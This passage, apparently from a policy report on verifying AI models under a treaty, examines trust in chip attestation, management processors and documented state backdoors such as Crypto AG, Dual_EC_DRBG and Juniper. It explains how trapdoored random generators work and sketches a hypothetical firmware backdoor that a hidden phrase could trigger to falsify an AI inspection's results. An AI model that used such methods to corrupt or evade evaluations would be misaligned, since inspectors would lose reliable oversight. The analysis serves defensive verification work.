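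The Boot Guard keys were for equipment makers' firmware and weren't Intel's own root keys, but the leak also affected devices from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Binarly found no malicious code in MSI's published firmware. The keys are hard to withdraw because each machine has a hash of the maker's key permanently set in its fuses. Binarly warns that revoking such a key can take years or be impossible.

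Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode, so an attack required no stolen key. According to a bulletin that AMD published in February 2025, someone with administrator rights on a server could load malicious microcode and defeat the enclave's protection. In April, AMD added Zen 5, a newer processor design, to the list of affected products. A host state has administrator rights on its own servers, so it could have had most of the benefits of malicious signed firmware without anyone at AMD knowing.

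AMD released new microcode, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. According to Ubuntu, a Linux distributor, a full repair also needs an upgrade from the server's manufacturer. Inspectors can now refuse unpatched machines, but before the disclosure they would have had no reason to.

### Which forgeries the remedies would expose

Engineers have several partial remedies to offer. None of them covers everything.

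| Remedy | Fictitious chip | Copied key | Misreporting firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of certificates | Exposes it if inspectors also count the chips | No | No |
| Keys generated only on the chip | No | Prevents it if the vendor's account is true | No |
| Physically unclonable functions | No, unless inspectors register each chip themselves | Makes it harder | No |
| Several officers for each signature | Only if an officer talks | Only if the rule covers stored secrets and an officer talks | Only if an officer talks |

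With a public log, the vendor has to publish every certificate it issues in a list that nobody can secretly edit, and inspectors reject any certificate that isn't there. Web browsers such as Chrome now require this for websites. It works well there because a site's owner, such as Google, can watch the log for certificates in its name that it never requested. A fictitious chip has no owner to do this, so the vendor could log its certificate openly, and inspectors would discover the fraud only when they compared the log with the chips in the building.

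A single AMD chip can have millions of certificates, so it would be easier to log each chip's identity once, at the factory, than to log every certificate. A vendor that planned far enough ahead could still add a few spare identities to the log.

If a chip generates its own key and never releases it, the vendor has nothing to copy, but this is difficult to confirm from outside. The vendor also designs the circuit that supplies the random numbers used to make the key, and if it could predict them, it could work out the key without storing a copy. On-chip generation also doesn't stop the vendor from vouching for fictitious chips, because it can still certify a key generated anywhere.

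A physically unclonable function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The chip derives its key from this output, so the factory doesn't have to write a key into the fuses. Gloria Z argues that inspectors will have to trust the vendor about where keys come from unless something like this ties each identity to a physical chip. But the vendor handles the chip before anyone else and writes the firmware that uses the key, so it might read the key once and keep it, even though it can't clone the circuit.

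Inspectors could make any of these methods more effective by registering the chips themselves. Sakurai proposes something similar for a different problem, in which an attacker passes off a machine in their possession as one in a guarded data centre. The organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for each chip's identity number, and a verifier accepts a report only if this certificate and the vendor's certificate identify the same chip. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds.

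Under a treaty, a joint team could sign these certificates when the host state installs the chips. An attestation from an invented chip would then fail. But a false certificate in a registered chip's name would pass, because Sakurai's design relies on the vendor to link the chip's identity number to its key. Registering the keys directly would prevent this. Sakurai decided against it because the keys change with every security update and would need to be registered again each time, but two rival states might accept the extra work. Even then, an attestation signed with a copy of a registered key would pass.

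Requiring several officers for each signature is a good defence against a thief or one corrupt employee. It would have made DigiNotar's break-in harder, if the officers had to approve each certificate rather than switch the key on for the day. It does much less against a government, which can give all the officers the same order. An officer from the inspecting state would be outside that government's power, but would see only a list of public keys, with no way to tell which of them came from real chips.

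A public log of every signed firmware version would help prove sabotage if someone captured a version that wasn't in it, but it wouldn't help anyone find such a version. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to the verifier. The host state would then have to worry about what the verifier approved, so both states would probably insist on a veto. To use it sensibly, they would have to read the vendor's source code.

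## Management processors inside CPUs and GPUs

Much of the vendor's firmware runs on a *management processor*, a small, separate computer inside the CPU, the GPU or a companion chip, with more privilege than the operating system. Intel's version is the Management Engine, AMD's is the Secure Processor, and Nvidia's GPUs have several. People have suspected for years that these processors are backdoors. That suspicion usually combines three claims: that a management processor has enough privilege to control the machine in secret, that it has had flaws attackers could exploit, and that somebody built it to serve a state. There is good evidence for the first two, but the researchers who have taken these processors apart have not reported any for the third.

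### What they do

Intel puts the Management Engine in a companion chip that handles most of the traffic between the main processor and other devices. *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty et al., 2022) is Intel's own account of the engine. It has a simple processor, its own memory and an operating system based on Minix, a small Unix-like system. The engine starts before the main processor, which can't run until the engine has loaded firmware for the power controller. It can use wired and wireless networks. On business PCs with a feature called Active Management Technology (AMT), an administrator can use the engine to view the screen, type and restart the machine remotely. This works even when the PC is off, as long as it has power and a network connection.

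Consumer PCs and servers don't have AMT, but remote management is still a concern in data centres because servers often have a separate chip for it, the baseboard management controller. Shen and Qin used one to install firmware for AMD's Secure Processor, and Gu and colleagues list it as a way to reach a GPU's settings without going through the operating system.

Accounts differ on how much of the computer's memory the Management Engine can reach. A researcher at Positive Technologies, a security company that has studied the engine for years, describes its access as unrestricted in *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*. Intel (2020) points out that VT-d, a feature of its main processors, can block such access when properly configured. Both accounts can be right because the protection depends on that configuration.

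AMD introduced the Secure Processor in 2013. Google's security teams reviewed it with AMD's help, and *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. It checks the machine's start-up software before letting the main processor cores run. It also has direct access to the machine's memory and manages the keys that encrypt that memory. Outside data reaches it mainly through three channels, none of which is a network connection: firmware stored in a flash chip, commands from the start-up software, and commands from the software that runs the server.

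On Nvidia's H100, the Foundation Security Processor checks and launches the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which then manages the GPU and negotiates encryption keys with the driver on the CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU System Processor communicates only with that driver. SEC2 guards the GPU's identity key and decrypts incoming data. Some equipment also has a Microchip security chip that checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware, so an inspecting state would have to trust Microchip as well as Nvidia.

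| | Intel Management Engine | AMD Secure Processor | Nvidia H100 security and system processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it start? | Before the main processor | Before the main processor cores | As the GPU starts up |
| What memory can it reach? | The computer's memory, unless VT-d blocks it | The computer's memory, and it manages the encryption keys | The GPU's memory and buffers shared with the CPU |
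| Can it use a network? | Yes | No direct connection described | No direct connection described |
| Who signs the firmware? | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
| What can outsiders read? | Compressed code that researchers have unpacked | Source code for part of the firmware on one chip generation | Source code for the driver, but not for most of the firmware |
| Does the enclave depend on it? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |

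### Which ones the enclave needs

Enclaves need the Management Engine the least of these processors, although it attracts the most suspicion. Intel states in its paper about a flaw in the engine that the flaw does not affect SGX, apart from a secure clock and counter on client machines such as PCs. TDX uses SGX enclaves to sign its attestations, so it probably doesn't rely much on the engine either, although Intel wrote the paper before TDX was on sale. A host state might therefore be able to turn off most of the Management Engine and still produce valid attestations.

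AMD's Secure Processor is necessary for both attestation and running the computer at all, because it creates the attestation reports, manages the enclave's memory keys and starts the main cores. Nvidia's management processors are just as necessary, because they sign the GPU's report and set up its encrypted connection with the CPU.

The owner of an AMD server can't replace the Secure Processor's firmware, which makes people suspicious of the processor. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) explains the reason for this restriction: an enclave can't protect a customer from whoever runs the server if that person controls the firmware. Under a treaty, an inspecting state would want the same restriction on the host state, because it makes the processor useful for checking a rival.

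### Enough privilege to take secret orders

An attacker can control a machine through its management processor only if the processor has enough privilege and the attacker has a way to send it commands. All of these processors are highly privileged. The Management Engine also has a network connection, but a host state could disconnect the machine from outside networks or filter its traffic.

A backdoor in a management processor could falsify the results of an inspection. Suppose the United States is inspecting a Chinese model on a server with an AMD processor. The American inspectors' questions arrive encrypted, so Chinese engineers can't read them, but AMD's Secure Processor can read the memory where the enclave decrypts them. If its firmware contained a backdoor, a particular phrase in one of the questions could trigger it to change the answers so that the model failed the inspection. China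 couldn't filter out the phrase without seeing the questions, and the enclave is designed to keep them hidden.

Stealing the model this way would be harder, because the reply is supposed to contain only a score and China could limit the reply's size. Nobody has reported finding a trigger like this in a real chip, but a processor with no network connection could still receive commands this way.

### Flaws that attackers could use

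In May 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw in AMT that let an attacker on the network take control of a PC's remote management features without any privileges on the machine. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists affected firmware for the first seven generations of Intel's Core processors (Intel, 2017). The network attack worked only if somebody had set up AMT, but an attacker with local access could set it up first. A researcher at the security company Embedi had reported the flaw, and Intel released a detection tool and corrected firmware.

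One flaw let strangers remotely take over a feature of Intel's Management Engine. Attackers have used it, according to the US cyber security agency's assessment in CIRCL's *CVE-2017-5689* (2017). But the flaw did not affect servers running Intel's server firmware, so it would probably not have helped anyone interfere with an AI evaluation in a data centre.

The flaw that Intel described in 2020 was in the engine's permanent code. Each time the engine started, its memory was unprotected for a few hundred microseconds, during which another component in the same chip could read or change it. An attacker might have used this to take over the engine and get its keys. Intel couldn't replace the permanent code in chips it had already sold, so it released firmware that blocked the known attacks. It also corrected the hardware in newer chips. Researchers at Positive Technologies demonstrated an attack,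 but only on a machine whose manufacturer had not completed the final security settings.

A similar flaw in AMD's Secure Processor matters more for enclaves. According to Shen and Qin, the attack in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) disturbed the chip's power supply so that it accepted malicious firmware. *faulTPM* (2023) points out that AMD cannot fix the flaw because it is in permanent code. The security model for enclaves normally excludes physical attacks like this because cloud customers worry mainly about malicious software. A host state, however, would have its own engineers on site and plenty of time to attempt one.

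Shen and Qin extracted the seed behind AMD's attestation keys without physical access to the chip. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had listed in 2021 without technical details. AMD replied that its expert saw no need to act on the second part of the attack, because it depended on the flaw already disclosed. An inspecting state would want to stop accepting attestations from the affected chips, even though AMD's reasoning may be a reasonable way to sort bug reports.

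Nvidia's firmware is harder to examine. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands sent to the GPU System Processor, but not all the information used to track them. They think a malicious host could alter the unencrypted part to repeat, reorder or skip commands.

Gu and colleagues also tried to read every control register that a host can address on the GPU, about 4.2 million locations. In the ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. Nvidia has published no list explaining what those 1,042 registers do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they need to stay readable. They call the registers a security concern but do not claim that they are a backdoor.

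### The setting made for a US government programme

The most interesting evidence of a government link is a hidden setting in Intel's Management Engine. In 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies examined the software Intel gives motherboard makers to configure the engine. In its files, they found a field called "reserve_hap" with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" next to it. High Assurance Platform was a security programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

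Positive Technologies' *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes an undocumented setting that stopped Intel's Management Engine from responding to the operating system. With the setting on, the engine still prepared the hardware and started the main processor, but then went into a loop instead of launching its other programs. The title of The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) is slightly misleading, since the switch turns off most of the engine but leaves the computer running.

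Intel confirmed the connection with the High Assurance Platform programme, telling the researchers that equipment manufacturers had requested the change for a customer evaluating the programme. Intel also said that it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

With the setting on, the engine's permanent code and four firmware modules still run, and a flaw in any of them could be dangerous. For this reason, Pearson (2017) objected to calling the engine disabled in a mailing-list reply titled *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*. Positive Technologies also found that the setting changes something in Boot Guard, Intel's check on start-up firmware, but could not work out what.

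One explanation for the setting is that the NSA knew about a backdoor in the Management Engine and wanted to protect American computers from it. Another is that the NSA knew of no backdoor and just wanted to turn off a privileged processor it didn't need, as any security agency would. Positive Technologies thinks the purpose was to reduce the risk of leaks. Both explanations predict the same setting, so its existence is only weak evidence for one over the other.

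Intel made a change for a government programme without documenting it publicly. A rival state would therefore be justified in doubting that a vendor's documentation is complete when the vendor offers it as reassurance.

### Why a bug says little about intent

A deliberate backdoor may look just like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues found an error in AMD's firmware, in an older version of its enclave technology, that would have been very useful to a spy. The firmware decrypted private data in a shared area of memory and didn't clear the area afterwards. Because of a mistake in another command, the firmware then included some of the leftover data when it calculated an authentication code, a short value used to detect tampering.

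The reviewers placed one unknown byte next to 15 known bytes, then tried the byte's 256 possible values until they got the same code. They repeated this one byte at a time until they had recovered all the protected machine's memory. With another version of the attack, they recovered part of a private key that identified the platform.

Google's team reported this as a bug, and AMD fixed it. Nothing suggests that anyone planted it, but a deliberate flaw could have looked the same, and AMD would still have fixed it once Google found it. To establish intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as internal documents, a witness, or code with no plausible innocent purpose.

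### How the vendors answer

Intel argues that computers need the Management Engine. Gehler and colleagues say it starts and configures hardware, manages business computers remotely, and runs security features such as copy protection for films. But the hidden setting showed that a computer can run with most of this firmware inactive. The need to start the hardware justifies only the small part that stays active, and a server used for treaty inspections has little use for film protection. The argument is stronger for AMD's and Nvidia's management processors, because the companies' enclaves can't work without them. Neither argument explains why only the vendor should be able to approve the firmware.

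Intel has also published a fairly detailed description of the engine's design, including where it keeps the firmware signing keys (in a hardware security module at a secured facility). Outsiders can check this description for inconsistencies, but they can't use it to confirm that a particular chip follows the design. A Positive Technologies researcher who wrote about breaking one of the engine's keys still called its security architecture highly reliable.

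The vendors' best evidence is that they have allowed outside review. AMD gave Google's team source code and sample chips, and Forshaw (2022) reports that the team found 19 issues, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption, which AMD has fixed. Google then worked with Intel to review TDX before its release and confirmed 10 vulnerabilities (Google Project Zero, 2023). A company hiding a backdoor would risk exposing it by letting skilled security researchers read its code for months.

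These reviews leave a lot unchecked. Google is an American company that runs its cloud on these vendors' chips, so China would not regard it as independent. The AMD review concentrated on the enclave firmware and the cryptographic code for the Milan generation, and four years later Shen and Qin broke that generation through its permanent start-up code. A review of source code also doesn't prove that the vendor put that code on every chip.

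Nvidia has offered less. In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company, its chief security officer published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post denying the suspicions. The post argues that a hidden control would help hackers and that security requires internal testing and independent validation, but it names no one who has independently validated the GPU's firmware. The denial may well be true, but a rival state can't check it.

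### Steps towards open firmware

AMD has gone furthest in publishing code for its management processor. In 2023, it announced that it was releasing the source code for its enclave technology so that customers could review it (AMD, 2023). It published one version of the enclave firmware, for its Genoa server processors. Shen and Qin report that soon after the release, an outside researcher, Tom Dohrmann, found several flaws, including typing errors and missing checks on input.

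But the release covers only part of what runs on the Secure Processor. AMD's attestation reports also give only a version number for the firmware, so an inspecting state could read all the published code without knowing whether a chip was running it.

AMD is also developing openSIL, open-source code to replace the closed software that initializes its processors. It plans to use openSIL with its Venice server processors, but Phoronix's *AMD Reveals Latest Plans For Open-Source openSIL With Replacing AGESA* reports that this generation will still need closed Secure Processor firmware that runs before the main cores start. The layer that signs attestations therefore remains closed.

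Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit* reported in 2023 that Google was helping Intel publish the TDX firmware in a form that outsiders could rebuild and compare. In 2025, CENSUS still found no way to reproduce the TDX module's hash. If the hash could be reproduced, an inspecting state could check the module for itself, but not the Management Engine's firmware. Nvidia has published source code for its driver and verification tools, but most of the code that protects the GPU's enclave remains closed.

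Baker and colleagues want AI chips to adopt openly published and heavily vetted designs for secure start-up and enclaves, but they list both the designs and their adoption as unfinished work. Inspectors would also have to check the code permanently built into the chip, which isn't normally included in firmware files. When Positive Technologies studied Intel's Management Engine in 2017, there was no publicly known way to read that code from the chip, so the researchers had to work out what it did from a copy they believed Intel had left in pre-release firmware.

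## Documented and alleged state backdoors in commercial security products

Governments have secretly weakened commercial security products, in one case for about half a century, and an inspecting state would want to know how. Nobody has shown that a government planted a backdoor in an Intel, AMD or Nvidia chip. The evidence for backdoors in other products varies a lot in strength. Two spy agencies wrote histories of their work with the Swiss company Crypto AG, while the claim that China put spy chips in Supermicro's servers rests mainly on anonymous sources.

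### Crypto AG and Philips

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From June 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each secretly owned half of the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed this, drawing on a 96-page CIA history and a parallel BND account. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, then obtained the CIA history separately. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), confirms that the history is genuine, though often inaccurate about Switzerland.

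Boris Hagelin, the Swedish founder of Crypto AG, had helped American codebreakers since the 1950s by keeping his best machines from certain countries. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the arrangement changed in the mid-1960s, when the company began moving from mechanical machines to electronic ones built around shift registers. A shift register holds a row of bits, moves them along one place at each step and fills the gap by adding together bits from chosen positions. The bits that drop off the end form a stream that is used to scramble the message. Peter Jenks of the NSA worked out how to design the circuit so that this stream looked random but the NSA could still break it. The Americans could then go beyond withholding secure machines and get other countries to use machines whose messages the NSA could read.

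The two agencies bought the company for $5.75 million according to Miller, or about $7 million according to Crypto Museum. They hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and bearer shares, which carry no names and belong to whoever holds them. They also needed cover for supplying the algorithms. German codebreakers worked through an advisory board from the engineering company Siemens. The NSA used a fake consultancy and the American electronics company Motorola, which built the NSA's algorithm into an important series of machines.

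Miller reports that Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else. A chip vendor could likewise give different customers different firmware.

Very few people at the company knew the truth, and after the purchase only one board member knew about the CIA. But the engineers kept noticing that the algorithms were weak. In 1977 the chief executive fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. Two other engineers became convinced that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of coded text with the original message. One of them, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't read the messages. The factory had put the algorithm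 into 50 machines before executives found out, and the company sold those machines to banks to keep foreign governments from getting them.

The agencies wanted an expert whom the engineers wouldn't challenge, so in 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. He met the codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to the company. They agreed that each weakened design had to pass the usual statistical tests, and that the weakness had to look like a mistake if anyone found it.

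Widman also reassured suspicious customers. In 1982 Argentina concluded that its encryption machines had exposed its communications to Britain during the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told officials that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler, but that their main Crypto AG machine was unbreakable. The officials believed him, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

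At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines. American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company had links to the West. If China accepted checks that ran on American chips, it would take on the kind of dependence it avoided then.

The CIA and BND's secret ownership of Crypto AG came to light gradually. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the CIA's involvement. After nine months Crypto AG paid $1 million for his release, using money the BND secretly supplied. He then told the Swiss press about his suspicions, and Swiss police investigated but couldn't establish who owned the company. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* described some of the NSA's dealings with Crypto AG, and several governments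 cancelled or suspended contracts. The BND had sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The full story was published in February 2020, fifty years after the two agencies bought the company.

Several other countries exploited the weakness in the meantime. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) describes a secret alliance of Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The BND gave its partners details of the rigged algorithms, but each partner had to work out how to break them. Dutch codebreakers could read Argentina's naval and diplomatic messages before the Falklands War began. When Britain asked for help, a Dutch specialist travelled there and explained how the machines worked.

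The Swiss intelligence service learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG. It started collecting technical information so that it could break the company's machines too, and later did so with American consent. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the GPDel's findings, only the service's successive heads and at most two other employees knew. They did not tell any defence minister until 2019.

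The Crypto AG case is relevant to the idea of using a vendor from a third state because the company's customers thought they were buying from a neutral country. The GPDel points out that foreign spies may want to work through Swiss companies for that reason. It concluded that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, since the government can inspect and influence only products developed and made in Switzerland. Swiss suppliers weren't completely safe either. Omnisec, another Swiss company, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, though the authorities found the problem and fixed it.

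The Dutch company Philips also cooperated. In the late 1970s it made a secure cipher machine for NATO called the Aroflex, and Dutch codebreakers helped it design a weaker version to sell commercially. To break a message, they had to solve one of 2^24 (about 17 million) systems of equations, which was too much for an ordinary computer of the time. Philips designed a special chip that took 150 clock cycles per system. At a million cycles a second, trying every system took:

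150 × 2^24 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2,517 seconds, or about 42 minutes

The Dutch sold this device to the United States and their alliance partners. At the request of the United States, Philips later produced another rigged version for Turkey, a NATO member. A separate Dutch agency arranged this and didn't tell the Dutch codebreakers for several years, so they were puzzled when unfamiliar coded messages began to come out of Turkey.

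### Network equipment altered in transit

The NSA has also planted backdoors without help from the manufacturer. An internal NSA article from June 2010 describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In one case, an implant contacted the NSA after several months and gave the agency access to a foreign network. Photographs with the article show workers opening a Cisco box. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* (2014).

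The evidence is strong because it comes from the NSA's own description of its work. Nothing in it suggests that Cisco knew, and Cisco's chief executive wrote to President Obama to complain. The method affected only chosen customers, so an identical router sold to anyone else would not have been tampered with.

A host state that ordered AI chips from abroad would face the same risk. Attestation should expose some firmware changes but might not reveal an extra component on the circuit board. If the vendor's home government also had the firmware signing key, it could install signed firmware on chips in transit, with at most a few of the vendor's staff involved.

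### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government openly proposed a backdoor. The Clipper chip, which the NSA designed, encrypted phone calls with a strong algorithm. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government planned to keep a copy, split between two federal agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent out the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's secret key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the secret key, decrypt the call's key and listen.

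*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2018) explains that the NSA uses the term "NOBUS", for "nobody but us", for a backdoor meant to be secure against everyone except those with the right keys. The US government's Clipper chip was designed this way, but in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a flaw let users keep its strong encryption while defeating the police access. A receiving chip checked the access data with only a 16-bit checksum, so someone could try random data until it passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

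Of these cases, Clipper most closely resembles the situation of a vendor that can recreate its chips' keys, as AMD almost certainly can. A government that obtained AMD's seeds would have the access to chip keys that the Clipper programme was meant to provide, but without public debate or the splitting of keys between two agencies.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST, the US standards agency, adopted in 2006. It turns a short secret number, called its state, into a long series of numbers that look random. Devices use these numbers as encryption keys, so anyone who can predict them can read messages encrypted with them.

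The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point Q by a whole number s means adding together s copies of Q. Computers can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x() gives the first coordinate of a point, each step of the generator calculates:

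output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(sP)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a secret number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, works out the point sQ and multiplies it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, and every later output follows from it.

The same calculation works with ordinary numbers. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so P = 3 × 5 = 15. If the state is 7, the observer sees 7 × 5 = 35. Multiplying by d gives 105, which equals 7 × 15. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide 35 by 5 to find the state, but nobody can do the equivalent on a suitable curve, so only someone who knows d can use the shortcut.

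The missing 16 bits have only 65,536 possible values, so a computer can try them all and see which one predicts the next output correctly.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, presented this attack in 2007. They showed that whoever chose the points could have kept d, but they didn't show that anyone had. Designers can avoid this suspicion by taking their constants from a source they couldn't have manipulated. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) gives the example of SHA-2, a family of hash functions whose constants come from the square and cube roots of small prime numbers. NIST never explained where the points in Dual_EC_DRBG came from. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) recounts that NIST gave this omission as a reason when it advised against using the generator in 2013.

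That was shortly after the *New York Times* reported on Snowden's documents. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the documents as confirmation that the NSA planted the backdoor on purpose. Checkoway and colleagues write only that the article strongly implied it. The newspaper didn't name the generator, but it described a 2006 standard with a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, and it's hard to see what else that could be. NIST removed the generator from its standard in 2014. Nobody has published the value of d for the standard's points, which would settle the matter.

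According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), the security company RSA made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, its encryption library, although researchers had raised doubts about it by 2005. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor* reports that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to adopt it. RSA denied making any contract with the intention of weakening its products. Both could be true if RSA took the money and trusted the NSA's advice. The 2016 work on hidden discrete logarithms found that products rarely used the generator, so the NSA probably gained less from it than from Crypto AG.

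A similar weakness would be very useful against an enclave. Anyone who could predict the key for its connection to the inspecting state could record the traffic and read the secret questions, and the attestation would still be genuine. Some Linux developers feared that Intel's hardware random number generator could hide such a backdoor. Nobody has shown that it does, but *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) warns that someone who can examine only a generator's output may have no way to tell.

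### An intruder changes the lock at Juniper

The American company Juniper Networks put the Dual_EC_DRBG generator into its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008. These firewalls also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper used its own point Q and fed the generator's output into a second generator, which should have hidden the numbers an attacker needs.

Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the firmware and found that the second generator never ran. One part of the program set a counter to 32, and the second generator used the same counter to check whether it had finished, so it always exited without producing any output. The VPN therefore used the first generator's raw output. In the same release, Juniper lengthened a random number that each device sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An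 attacker needs at least about 26 bytes, so the old length would have prevented the attack.

Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could now record a connection, work out the state from the unencrypted number and predict the secret key. The researchers tested this by buying a NetScreen device and installing firmware with a Q for which they knew d. They set up three types of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic.

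Juniper has never explained how it chose its original Q, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone had the matching d. According to CyberScoop, Juniper told Congress that it added the generator at the request of a customer it wouldn't name. Bloomberg Law's *Juniper Mystery Starts to Clear With Hackers, U.S. Role in View* (2021) covers an investigation that is quoted at more length on the mailing list BreachExchange. Employees told the investigation that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the generator, and that some engineers had worried about it. The Pentagon declined to comment.

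In 2012 an intruder changed Juniper's source code, replacing Q, a constant in the Dual EC random number generator used by its ScreenOS firewalls. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the device's self-test so that the test still passed. Changing a few constants was enough because Juniper's code already contained everything else the backdoor needed. Juniper distributed the altered version to customers as official software for about three years. The generator's output looked as random as before, so customers could not have detected the change by testing that output.

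Juniper found the unauthorised code in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after press coverage of the researchers' findings. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing that the second generator never ran. Juniper has not publicly named the intruder. Bloomberg attributed the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

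If Bloomberg is right, the NSA promoted a weak design, an American company adopted it to satisfy the Pentagon, and China then used it to read the traffic of that company's customers, which included the US government.

### Supermicro, ProASIC3 and Huawei

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published *The Big Hack*, the most famous claim of a hardware backdoor. It reported that Chinese military agents had pressured factories to add a tiny chip to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The chip supposedly gave attackers access through the server's baseboard management controller. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people and reported that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

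Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's first report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro tested its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro also rejected Bloomberg's second report, *The Long Hack* (2021), which quoted a few people by name and described a long-running US investigation.

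The attack is possible in principle, but nobody has publicly shown an altered motherboard. Snowden's documents and the CIA history came from people inside secret operations, whereas the chips in this story would have been in the data centres of companies with excellent security laboratories. Eight years without a specimen is a good reason to doubt at least the 2018 version.

The ProASIC3 chip has undocumented functions, and the dispute is over whether to call them a backdoor. Actel, an American company, made the chip for customers to configure themselves, including for military equipment. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods analysed the chip's electrical signals while sending it commands. They found the functions and extracted a secret key that unlocked them. They said an attacker with the key could bypass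 the chip's protection and read or change the customer's design.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that it had designed any feature to bypass users' security. It said the functions were a factory test facility, disabled in every chip it sold and inaccessible without the customer's passcode. The researchers had no evidence to support early news stories that blamed China, and an American company had designed the chip. A forgotten test mode is the more likely explanation. Manufacturers need test modes to find faulty chips, so AI chips will have them too, and an inspecting state would have to ask what each one can do and who has the keys.

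In February 2020 US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could secretly get into phone networks through the access built in for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, and the officials published no technical evidence.

Britain had the best opportunity to check Huawei's products for backdoors, because a centre near Oxford had examined the company's equipment and source code since 2010. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearances and a government-led board oversaw their work. The board's 2019 report described serious and persistent faults in the way Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and with known flaws. But the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the faults.

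The reviewers also struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks, because they couldn't reliably rebuild Huawei's software and get the same result. CENSUS had the same trouble with Intel's TDX module. So after years of access that few governments have had to a foreign vendor's code, British experts had found many bugs and no sign of a planted backdoor, but they couldn't rule one out.

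### Who knew, and for how long

| Case | Vendor's role | Who at the vendor knew | Time until exposure | Did other states use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Willing | A few executives and a recruited adviser; some engineers suspected | 50 years from the purchase | Yes, at least six |
| Philips | Willing | Some of its cryptographers and researchers | About 40 years | Yes, allies bought the device for breaking it |
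| Equipment altered in transit | None known | Apparently nobody | About 4 years from the NSA article | None known |
| Clipper chip | Openly cooperative | Everybody | None | None known |
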